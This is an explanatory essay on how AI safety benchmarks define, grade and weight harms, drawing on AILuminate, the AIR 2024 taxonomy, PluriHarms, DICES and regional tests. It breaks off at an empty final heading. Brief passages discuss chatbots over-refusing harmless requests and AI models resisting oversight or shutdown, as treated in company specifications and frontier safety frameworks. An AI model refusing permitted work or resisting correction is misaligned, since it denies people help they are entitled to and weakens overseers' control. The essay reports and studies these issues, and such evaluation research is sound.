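# AI safety evaluations for people who define safety differently

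## What do people disagree about when they disagree about AI safety?

An AI safety evaluation is a test that measures how often an AI system behaves in ways that the test's designers count as unsafe. The system is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to reply to what people type. The testers send it a long list of prompts, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or a message from someone who is thinking of hurting themselves, and record its replies. Developers consult the results when deciding whether to release a system, companies when deciding whether to buy one, and governments when writing rules.

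These readers do not all mean the same thing by "safe". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a user who wants to know how to weigh in as their family discusses euthanasia for a comatose, terminally ill uncle. People differ a good deal over whether a chatbot should reply that euthanasia can be an act of compassion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports more generally that developers find it hard to say precisely where acceptable behaviour ends, and that some now publish long specifications to try to do so.

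People disagree less about how to score tests of capability. Two examiners with opposite politics will mark a mathematics exam the same way because it has an answer key. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests with a set way of scoring) and illustrated the contrast with two OpenAI models. Saying that GPT-5 writes more coherently and knows more than the much older GPT-2 describes what the models can do. Someone could still judge GPT-5 less safe because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. The contrast is a matter of degree, since someone has to choose the problems for a mathematics exam, and safety also involves many questions of fact. Chemists can determine whether a recipe for a poison works, but deciding whether a chatbot should have given it to a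 particular user is partly a value judgement.

### From a prompt to a score

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test run by MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops standard tests for AI. The authors began with a taxonomy of 12 hazard categories, including hate, privacy, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm. Each category is a named group of harms for which the test reports results together. Contractors then wrote the prompts. The official set has 1,000 prompts for each category, and MLCommons keeps it secret so that developers cannot tune their systems to it.

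Software sends every prompt to the system and stores the answer. A grader, which can be a person or an AI model, then decides whether each answer is unsafe. MLCommons uses a panel of language models that apply a written standard, and people check a small percentage of the grades. If the panel finds 20 of the 1,000 answers in a category unsafe, the failure rate for that category is 2%. A system's score profile is the set of its failure rates in all categories, before anyone combines them.

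Finally, Ghosh and colleagues reduce the profile to one result by pooling the answers from all 12 categories and comparing the share that are unsafe with the share for a reference system. A system earns a "Very Good" if its unsafe share is at most half the reference system's, and a "Poor" if it is at least three times as high. Because every category has the same number of prompts, pooling gives the same result as a simple average of the 12 failure rates.

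Pass-fail rates leave out a good deal of information. They can count a nasty joke and a usable recipe for nerve gas equally, yet 79% of the benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues relied mainly or wholly on them. Reynolds (2026) also points out, in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, that a record of "refused" or "answered" doesn't show whether the system was safe, over-cautious, incapable or confused about the instruction.

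### Scope, grading and weight

People can part ways at several of these steps, and it matters which one, because the remedies differ.

Disagreements about scope concern which harms to include, and they arise when someone writes the taxonomy. An erotic story from a chatbot is a serious failure in an app for children, but in an app for adult fiction it may be the reason people pay. Ghosh and colleagues call such harms contextual hazards and let users of their standard leave the category out. Other gaps are harder to see. *SURE* (2026), a safety framework whose guidelines partly reflect South Korean values, includes a rule that a chatbot must not pretend to have a body, beliefs or relationships, which none of the 12 AILuminate categories covers. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a system that helps optimise a factory farm. People seldom discuss whether that counts as harm, whereas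 few object when a system refuses to help build a bomb. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus within the field on what AI safety covers. They argue that it should include social harms such as bias and loss of privacy as well as catastrophic ones such as large-scale terrorism.

A grading disagreement is about whether a particular answer is harmful. It arises when the grader reads the stored answers, and it can occur even between parties who agree completely on the list of categories. Suppose a user asks whether to take a painkiller alongside blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot gives specific advice and adds that the user should check with a doctor. The answer passes under the AILuminate standard because it includes a disclaimer and graders must not consider whether the advice is correct. It could fail under the *SURE* guidelines, which prohibit a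 system from giving specific medical advice unless it is passing on objective facts from reliable sources.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, give a compact way to write this down. A grader first places a text in a category κ (possibly "none") and at a severity σ. A safety policy s is then a rule μ that turns the pair into a verdict:

verdict = μ_s(κ, σ), which is either "safe" or "unsafe".

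Under one policy, the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" falls in the violence and hate category, but its severity is low because it is neutral information, so the policy classes it as "safe". Two parties can agree on the category and severity of a text and still have different rules about what to allow. For instance, accurate journalism needs to describe violence, while a general-purpose chatbot often restricts it. The parties can also disagree about severity, as people do about the borderline prompts in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026).

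The line between scope and grading is not always clear. Alloula and colleagues mention that a request about alcohol is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and fine elsewhere. This is a disagreement about grading if a test has a category for drugs and alcohol, and about scope if it doesn't. The distinction matters a lot in practice because a grader with other views can regrade stored answers about alcohol only if the testers asked about it.

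A weight disagreement is about how much each harm counts, and it enters only when someone combines the failure rates. A school that wants a homework helper may care most about how the system answers a pupil in distress, while a counterterrorism agency may care most about weapons. Both could accept every category and grade in the test and still want different systems.

Disagreements about how much weight to give each harm can be partly factual. Yu and colleagues took published results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hate prompts, so it failed about twice as often on hate. They then multiplied each failure rate by how common such prompts are in a collection of real conversations. This gave roughly 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate, widening the gap to about sixfold. Better data on use could bring two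 parties closer on how often a harm is likely to occur, but not on how bad one unsafe answer to a suicidal teenager is compared with one hateful paragraph.

### Four systems, three winners

An invented example shows how weights can affect results. Four systems, A to D, take the same test, and one grader marks all the answers. The table gives their failure rates in per cent, so lower is better.

| System | Weapons help | Hate | Self-harm |
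|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 6 |

To combine them, a reader picks a weighting: a set of non-negative numbers that add to 1 and say how much each category counts. The combined score is the weighted sum

S = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + w3·r3,

where r1, r2 and r3 are the failure rates for weapons help, hate and self-harm, and w1, w2 and w3 are their weights. With 80% on weapons help and 10% on each of the others, system A gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.2. The same arithmetic gives the rest.

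| Weighting (weapons / hate / self-harm) | A | B | C | D | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 5.0 | 3.67 | 5.33 | 5.0 | B |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.0 | A |
| 10 / 80 / 10 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | C |

Three systems can each claim to be the safest, on identical test results. (The example takes the rates as exact. With 1,000 prompts per category, C's lead of 0.2 over B in the last row would be well within sampling error.)

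System D never comes first, because B has a lower failure rate in all three categories. B therefore dominates D, meaning that it is at least as good in every category and better in at least one. Subtracting B's score from D's leaves w1 + w2 + 2·w3, which equals 1 + w3 because the weights add to 1, so D trails B by at least one point under any weighting. A and D tie at 5.0 under equal weights, so the average doesn't show that A, unlike D, is the best choice for someone who worries mostly about weapons.

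The same formula can represent some disagreements about scope. A reader who thinks hate doesn't belong in a safety test can set w2 to zero and split the weight between the other two categories, which puts A first with 3.0 against 4.0 for B. However, changing the weights can't add a category that is missing from the table.

Weighting every category equally is still a choice. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that control robots and other physical machines, uses equal weights as a "neutral default". But *Chapter 6 Weights*, a guide to building country indices, points out that weights reflect value judgements whichever method produces them, and that even an "unweighted" index has implicit weights. For example, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation are separate entries among the 12 AILuminate categories, so together they make up two twelfths of a plain average, or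 about 17%. If they were merged into one category, equal weighting would give them one eleventh, or about 9%, even if nobody had changed their mind about how bad these crimes are.

### Publishing the parts

If no weighting is neutral, testers might stop choosing one for everybody. They would instead publish at least the score profile, and perhaps the stored answers, and each party would combine the results according to its own view of harm. The school and the counter-terrorism agency could then reach different rankings from the same test without either rerunning it.

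Some evaluation frameworks already leave the choice of weights to users or stakeholders. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports an eight-part profile and prescribes no default weights, on the grounds that the right weights depend on context. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a dashboard for evidence under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The dashboard combines a safety score s with a measure of general capability c as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where the user sets w between 0 and 1. A system with s = 90 and c = 60 scores 90 when w is 0, 60 when w is one half, and 40 when w is 1. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) instead averages weights supplied by groups of stakeholders, which leaves open who decides how much each group counts.

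One worry is that the category scores may already contain someone's definition. A's 9% for hate reflects one grader's judgments, based on one written standard and on prompts that one set of people thought worth asking. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is unavoidable with any abstract and contested concept, because measuring it means choosing which of its meanings the numbers will reflect. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, somebody first has to decide which groups count. Test authors often acknowledge such choices. Ghosh and colleagues say they wrote their prompts and guidelines in line with US cultural norms, and *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out delegated tasks, includes a similar warning that its reviewers mostly worked in one US-based workplace. Reweighting the scores cannot undo these choices. D loses under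 every weighting of these three columns, but it might not lose under a stricter reading of hate, or if the test added a fourth category in which D does well.

Wallach and colleagues propose that test authors define the concept in writing before they build a test for it, so that people who are not engineers can join the debate. That seems right, and it would make the definition easier to contest. But the scores would still depend on a definition, and anyone who rejects it would need new grades or new prompts.

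The other worry is that anyone can choose a flattering weighting. A's developer could advertise the 80/10/10 score as a "security-first" rating, and C's developer could do the same with 10/80/10, without either falsifying anything. *EmbodiedGovBench* recommends a partial defence: reporting the ranking under at least three weightings and flagging every reversal. Dominance also helps, since D's developer can't find a weighting that puts D ahead. Neither protects against a developer who picks the categories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns of "pluralism washing", where technical ways of accommodating many values distract from questions of bias and power. An example would be a company that invites the public to set the weights but alone chooses the prompts and the grader.

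## Which harms do laboratories and governments count?

Readers of a test can reweight only the categories its designers chose. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a study from Stanford, Virginia Tech and eight other institutions, shows how much such categories differ by comparing what AI companies forbid with what governments regulate, based on policies as they stood in mid-2024. Several of those policies have changed, and the United States has revoked the only US policy in the study. The study is still a useful baseline because the researchers read every document the same way.

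### Twenty-four policies and 314 risks

The researchers collected eight government documents: two European Union (EU) laws, a US executive order from October 2023, and five Chinese regulations and standards. They added 16 documents in which nine developers tell users what they may not do with an AI model, such as OpenAI's usage policies and the licence for Meta's Llama models. They read each document line by line and recorded every risk it named explicitly.

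Different documents often describe nearly the same risk, so the researchers had to decide which entries to merge. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's rules for Gemma, a model that anyone can download, prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession. The researchers put both in a category for advice in heavily regulated industries. Only Google mentioned accounting and government services, so each became a separate entry at the lowest level. The researchers did this by hand because a language model might have invented risks.

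"AI Risk Categorization Decoded" lists 314 specific risks, grouped into 45 categories, then 16 broader ones, then four top-level groups. The taxonomy later became the basis of a test called AIR-Bench.

The taxonomy lists 314 specific risks partly because of how it combines categories. It pairs every kind of privacy violation with every type of sensitive data, which gives 72 risks. It also pairs discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, which gives another 60. Privacy and discrimination together make up 42% of the specific risks. If someone averaged test results over this taxonomy, the weight of each top-level group would depend heavily on the level at which they averaged.

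| Top-level group | Specific risks | Share of an average over 45 categories | Share of an average over 314 risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 38 | 13% | 12% |
| Content safety | 79 | 38% | 25% |
| Societal | 52 | 31% | 17% |
| Legal and rights-related | 145 | 18% | 46% |

Averaging over the four groups instead would give each of them 25%.

### The same word for different lists

The researchers sorted the 16 company documents into 13 sets, and all 13 mention harassment. At the most detailed level, however, harassment splits into 11 risks: bullying, threats, intimidation, shaming, humiliation, personal attacks, abuse, provocation, trolling, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and cursing. Only Cohere and DeepSeek named six of these, and no company named more.

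A policy that doesn't mention trolling may still prohibit it under a general ban on harassment, so the omission is weak evidence about what the company tolerates. But two graders applying the same one-line ban could easily disagree about whether it covers trolling, and reporting both sets of results as "harassment" would hide the disagreement.

The companies differed more clearly in what they prohibited under the category of celebrating suffering. Cohere's guidelines prohibited belittling victims or violent events. Mistral, a French company, prohibited denying well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust. DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese, prohibited whitewashing acts of war or aggression.

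Local law explains some of the variation. Disrupting social order, which includes subverting state authority and damaging state interests, appeared only in Chinese rules and in the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu. The researchers say that enforcing some of these rules amounts to censorship. Both companies' policies covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's 2023 measures on generative AI. DeepSeek, the only developer in the study that served China, the US and the EU, also had the broadest list. So these lists probably reflect a company's legal duties as much as its own view of harm. A company's products also affect what it lists. Stability AI, which makes image generators, was the only company to single out non-consensual nudity.

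The US order warned against AI that harms workers by undermining their rights, worsening the quality of their jobs, encouraging undue surveillance or disrupting the labour force. No company policy mentioned any of these harms, and neither did the EU or Chinese rules.

Governments named fewer categories than companies did. EU and Chinese rules each mentioned 23 of the 45 categories. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* gives two different counts for the US order, 16 and 20. Only seven of the EU's 23 categories had mandatory requirements under its AI Act. The rest appeared in sections such as the recitals, which explain a law's aims but aren't binding.

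The count of categories that all three jurisdictions share is also inconsistent. The researchers put it at seven but list ten:

- automated decision-making
- unsafe autonomous operation of systems
- advice in heavily regulated industries
- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
- privacy violations
- sensitive data
- discrimination
- other criminal activities

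Even ten would be less than a quarter of the 45. The researchers do find agreement in the details of some of them. Under automated decision-making, for example, all three jurisdictions mention algorithmic bias, a lack of human oversight and possible mistakes.

Weapons help, hate and self-harm, the harms in the invented example of systems A to D, don't have their own entries among the ten. Governments care about nerve gas, and the entry for other crimes might cover it. But a test limited to what these three sets of AI rules share would leave out much of what people expect from a safety test.

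### What governments have changed since

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. That order was the only document in the study to mention harm to workers, so none of the study's policies still in force mentions it. The revocation also made the list of shared categories out of date.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma that a neutral model should not favour. The order covers only government purchasing, so companies can still sell other models to the public, but developers with federal customers now have to check their models for political slant.

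The US government also began testing whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, a different kind of slant. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered this along with performance and security. The center found that the models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American models it used for comparison.

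A chatbot that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan could fail the American test, while one that rejects it could fail under a Chinese rule against undermining national unity. Both governments count political content as a risk, but they would want opposite verdicts on the same answer. Either government would have to regrade the answers to use the other's test, because weights are never negative and so can't turn a failure rate into a measure of success.

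The EU moved closer to the concerns of the leading laboratories. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess if they sign up:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act itself is binding. The ten shared categories of 2024 have no separate entry for weapons or cyberattacks, but they do include the unsafe autonomous operation of systems, which is close to loss of control.

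China has changed its list the least. The study covered the 2024 *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, whose appendix lists 31 risks, from promoting ethnic hatred to gender discrimination. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and kept the 31 risks. They fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and content too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

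### What laboratories ask of their models

A usage policy restricts what people may do with a model, whereas a safety test measures what the model itself does. For understanding safety tests, it makes more sense to compare companies' descriptions of how they want their models to behave. The 2024 study left these out. It also excluded the frameworks laboratories use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, because those track capabilities and do not prohibit uses.

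In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models are meant to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the firmest boundaries, or "red lines", had not changed. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) these included a ban on helping to create weapons of mass destruction.

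Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which relies more on judgement than on rules but lists some things that Claude models should never do. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and notes that some specialised ones don't fully fit. The definition of acceptable behaviour can therefore depend on the product, even within one company.

Both companies would object to a model that helped build a bioweapon. Three other kinds of failure are harder to place.

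**Refusing harmless requests.** When OpenAI announced an earlier version of its Model Spec, it endorsed "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. It also said that it meant the document to cover every reason for which its models should refuse, so a refusal for any other reason would be a mistake. Anthropic's constitution likewise treats over-caution as a real drawback. But both companies mostly discuss this as a failure to be helpful, and a test that counts only unsafe answers would give a chatbot that refused everything a failure rate of zero. The Chinese requirements of 2024, however, include over-refusal under security. They allow a service to refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture.

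**Political slant.** OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company not to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity. Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed on contested political questions, much as a civil servant would be. Here too, the companies are mainly describing fairness and honesty. A federal agency bound by the 2025 order may treat the same behaviour as a condition of buying the model.

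**Loss of human control.** The companies come closest to agreeing that this failure belongs under safety. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec has a section telling the model to support oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down, and to flag any sign that it is misaligned. Anthropic mainly uses the word "safe" in this sense. Lawfare, a site on law and security, explains that "broadly safe" in Anthropic's constitution means not undermining the appropriate mechanisms people use to oversee AI. Anthropic's outline of the constitution puts the ban on helping with bioweapons in the section on ethics, and "broadly safe" in a separate one. Claude's results on "safety" in this sense would therefore be quite different from a table of failure rates for weapons, hate and self-harm.

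OpenAI has also changed who can decide that something is a problem. Nobody outside the company used to be able to override the rule that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz notes that users now can. If a user tells an agent not to worry about leaving temporary files everywhere, leaving them may no longer violate the Spec, so a grader would need to see the user's instructions as well as the result.

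The frameworks for deciding on releases have a much narrower scope. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in that update and left it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, along with the risk that a model might resist people's attempts to direct it or shut it down. The two laboratories could have agreed on how persuasive their models were and still disagreed about whether that should affect a release. Neither framework listed hate speech as a dangerous capability, presumably because no realistic amount of it from a chatbot would be a catastrophe.

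Companies can also disagree about who can be harmed. Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that Anthropic's usage policy has barred "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models since 12 November 2026. The rule exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV have both rejected the premise that AI could be conscious, so they would presumably say that such behavior doesn't harm the model. Ordinary safety tests can't represent this disagreement because they grade how the model treats people.

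### A global list in Arabic and Russian

Test results would be hard to compare if every country had its own taxonomy of harms, so regional test designers often borrow a global one. MLCommons' hazard categories are a common choice.

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) uses the 12 categories of AILuminate but tests models in Arabic. It has 8,270 harmful prompts, each written in Modern Standard Arabic, which people use mainly in formal settings, and in the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan varieties, for a total of 49,620. Because all six versions of a prompt express the same intent, comparing the responses can show whether a model becomes less safe when people write the way they talk.

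They use two measures. Let F be a model's failure rate averaged over the categories, and f its failure rate in one category. Then

dialect shift = F(dialect) − F(standard Arabic)

category deviation = [f(dialect) − f(standard Arabic)] − dialect shift.

Suppose that system B's failure rates of 4, 3 and 4% for weapons help, hate and self-harm came from prompts in standard Arabic, and that in Moroccan Arabic it scored 4, 3 and 10%. Its average would rise from 3.67% to 5.67%, a dialect shift of 2 points. Self-harm rose by 6 points, 4 more than the average, so its deviation is 4. The other two categories didn't change, so their deviations are −2. Someone who saw only the average could think the system was slightly less safe across all three categories, when only self-harm got worse.

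Abdelnasser and colleagues found that the models ranked in largely the same order across the varieties of Arabic. However, a model's results in standard Arabic didn't predict whether it would do better or worse in a dialect, or by how much, and the averages sometimes hid a decline in particular categories. These findings are good evidence for publishing results by category and by variety, but weaker evidence on whether the categories suit Arabic-speaking countries. The 12 categories don't include alcohol, for example, although requests about it are unsafe in many of those countries, according to Alloula and colleagues. Using a borrowed list makes the results easier to compare with English ones, but it also keeps that list's omissions.

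A Russian project adapted the MLCommons list instead. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a guard model, a small AI model that labels messages to or from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. The paper reports 14 harm categories for the model's training data and includes a table that maps them to a 14-code version of the MLCommons list. The mapping loses much of the detail. Religion, discrimination, Nazi propaganda and offensive language all map to hate, while drugs, financial crime and child labour all map to non-violent crime. Someone could combine results from the Russian categories to get a rough figure for hate, but couldn't work out how a model handles religion from a global hate score.

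Some pairs don't match well. The crosswalk maps the Russian category for politics to the MLCommons code for elections, but the guard model's instructions define politics as extremist operations, false information about the authorities and disinformation about the military, without mentioning elections. A score for "elections" from this system would therefore mean something very different from a score for voting misinformation in an American test. The Russian category would have no counterpart in AILuminate, because none of its 12 categories is for elections.

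Oblakov and colleagues write that their taxonomy encodes one deployment policy and is not meant as a general account of harm. They say that what counts as unsafe in politics or religion is a product decision, and that operators with other policies should relabel the data and retrain the model.

They are less open about a fifteenth category. It has 2,948 training examples, more than all but three of the categories they report, yet they leave its name and separate results out of the report. When they print the guard model's instructions, they replace the category with a placeholder that refers readers to a file released with the model. But people who read only the report see totals that include a harm they can't identify.

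The report has enough numbers to estimate how the model did on the unnamed topic. One of the Russian test sets covers 17 topics, with 220 harmful and 220 harmless messages for each. The model missed 4.4% of the 3,740 harmful messages, or about 165. The results for the 16 named topics add up to 111 misses. If all these figures come from the same run, the model missed between 52 and 55 of the 220 harmful messages on the unnamed topic, allowing for rounding. That is about a quarter, while the highest miss rate among the named topics is 5.5%. An operator who cares about the unnamed topic would have good reason to want its miss rate, which the published total of 4.4% doesn't show.

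## Do people agree on whether a given answer is harmful?

A different grader might have given system A a failure rate for hate well below 9%. People mostly agree about extreme cases but often disagree about the ones in between. In HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, raters disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). For 43% of 950 disputed posts in a separate test set, raters disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive. If a test counts hate speech as unsafe but allows offensive language, its results will depend heavily on who grades posts like these.

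### A hundred people rate 150 prompts

Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms to study the cases in between. They started with 5,692 prompts from AIR-Bench, the test based on the taxonomy of 314 risks, and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. The mildest version of a prompt about guns asked how to buy one legally, and the most harmful asked for a guide to smuggling them. Other models tagged each of the 62,612 versions with the harmful actions and effects it might lead to and the values at stake, such as privacy.

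A search algorithm then picked 150 prompts that covered these features fairly evenly. The target was for 64% of them to come from the three middle levels of harm, where the researchers expected people to disagree, and only 2% from the two ends.

One hundred people in the United States rated the harm of every prompt from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and one about trafficking children across borders marked the top. Average ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a correlation of 0.59), and people disagreed most about the middle and upper-middle levels. One of the most divisive prompts was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Six extra prompts from other tests received much clearer ratings: the three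 obviously harmful ones averaged 92 and the three obviously harmless ones averaged 7.

Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings. People gave higher ratings to prompts that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime, and lower ratings to those that involved psychological or social harm. The raters' traits explained only 2%, or 7% once the model included combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Some traits mattered only for particular harms. Religious raters, for instance, reacted more strongly to sexual content but weren't stricter overall.

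Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4.1 could predict a person's ratings of 50 prompts from that person's ratings of the other 100.

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 |
| The average ratings of all raters | 25.4 |
| A summary of the person's values, inferred from their ratings | 23.3 |
| The person's own ratings | 19.6 |

Fitting the predictions to individuals cut the error by about 23% compared with fitting them to the average. This is good evidence that people differ in stable ways, but it doesn't show that the differences are all about values. A model given 100 of someone's ratings can also learn that they tend to use the top of the scale. An error of 20 points still leaves a lot unexplained, some of which is probably noise.

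PluriHarms also can't show how often people disagree about real answers, because its raters never saw a chatbot refuse, give a partial answer or add a warning.

### What a rating form leaves out

*Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) looked at people's reasons for their judgments. The researchers asked 637 people to judge 1,000 images that AI models had made from prompts designed to provoke harmful output. Raters scored how harmful each image was to themselves and to others, and could tick boxes for bias, sexual content and violence or add a comment. They left 5,372 comments, about one for every six judgments.

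Many comments described things the form had no box for. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, many of them about images the rater hadn't marked as harmful. Distorted faces disturbed people, although developers usually treat distortion as a quality problem. Some raters also judged the prompt, despite instructions to focus on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Nudity also seemed to distract raters from other problems in the same image, such as stereotypes.

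The raters consistently rated the images as more harmful to others than to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, the gap was 0.34 points among White raters but 0.14 among Black raters, and 0.36 among men but 0.22 among women. So if a question doesn't specify who might be harmed, the answer may depend on whom the rater has in mind. For one image, whose prompt involved a racial slur, every Black rater chose "safe" and every other rater chose "unsafe".

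The comments are better evidence of what the form missed than of how many people cared about it. A third of the raters wrote nothing, and the researchers couldn't ask follow-up questions. Using GPT-4o, they found moral reasoning in 24% of the comments, but that figure is very rough. When they tested the method on Reddit posts, it found at most 42% of the passages that trained people had tagged for any one moral concern.

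### Merging the labels

Most tests reduce several people's judgements to one label, usually by majority vote. *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2024), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, examined what this does to safety data from demographically varied raters. It found that the labels contradicted each other, and that the usual ways of merging them didn't remove the contradictions but did erase differences between people who belonged to different combinations of groups.

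Suppose eight of ten raters find a chatbot's joke harmless, and the two who object are the only older women. The majority label is "safe", which hides their objection. Reporting the results only by gender could also hide it if younger women outvote the older ones, and reporting them only by age could hide it if older men do.

A 2023 dataset called DICES keeps every rating, so researchers can use it to check for such effects. One part has 350 conversations with a chatbot, each rated by 123 people. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that most demographic groups objected to some conversations that the majority considered safe. They also found differences between groups. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended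 to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Merging doesn't always favour one group, though, and checking whether it does requires keeping the individual labels. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) measured how well individual raters agreed with the merged labels in a sentiment dataset. Average agreement was 0.42 for moderates, 0.40 for conservatives and 0.38 for liberals, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

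### Differences between countries

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched more than 1,000 records and found only eight safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. One was D3, an earlier study in which about 4,300 people from more than ten countries rated how offensive they found about 4,600 pieces of text. Another was a second part of DICES, in which people from the United States and India rated 990 conversations.

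They modelled each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + background + rater + item + remainder

Here "background" covers the rater's age, gender, ethnicity and cultural zone (a group of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey). "Rater" is how strict the person is overall, and "item" is how harmful people generally find the text. Including the cultural zone improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, even after the model had accounted for demographics. However, it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5% on average, so people from the same zone still differ a great deal.

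Saakyan and colleagues then estimated how often a test would miss something by leaving out part of the world. They divided countries into four groups and looked for items that exactly one group would consider unsafe. From the votes in each group they calculated H, the probability that most people in that group would call the item unsafe. The score for a group is

S = H for that group × (1 − H) for each of the other groups,

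and the item counts as culturally sensitive if S is above 0.5 for one of them. About 10% of items passed this threshold in most of the datasets. In the second part of DICES, only the Indian side would have considered 107 of the 990 conversations unsafe, and only the American side another 23.

The 10% figure depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the share of sensitive items falls to about 3%. Chance can also make an item count as sensitive when few people rate it. If all three raters from one group call an item unsafe, but only one of three from another group does, the formula for H gives 0.94 and 0.31, so S is 0.94 × 0.69, or about 0.64, and the item counts as sensitive. But if each of the six people had the same two-in-three chance of saying "unsafe", a split like this would still happen about 13% of the time. Small samples probably aren't the whole explanation, since the DICES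 conversations had dozens of ratings each, but I'd take the 10% as a rough guide, as the researchers do.

 

Newer tests cover more languages, but often with few raters. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) checked its automatic grader against one person per country, so a difference between the Japanese and Spanish raters could be personal rather than national. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) used three local raters for each answer in a sample from six Asia-Pacific countries. Raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so they can object to an answer without calling it unsafe. For example, advice to give someone a clock is physically harmless, but it breaks a taboo in Chinese-speaking cultures because the Chinese phrase sounds like attending a funeral. Three people are still too few to establish what people in a country think, and the published method takes a majority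 vote among them.

*BabelSafe* (2026) had ten raters per item, in 13 language settings, judge whether the item broke a rule they were given. Individual raters agreed with the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% on chatbot responses written to be borderline. Because the raters were given the rule, these disagreements are probably more about how to apply it than about whether it is a good one.

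### Telling values from noise

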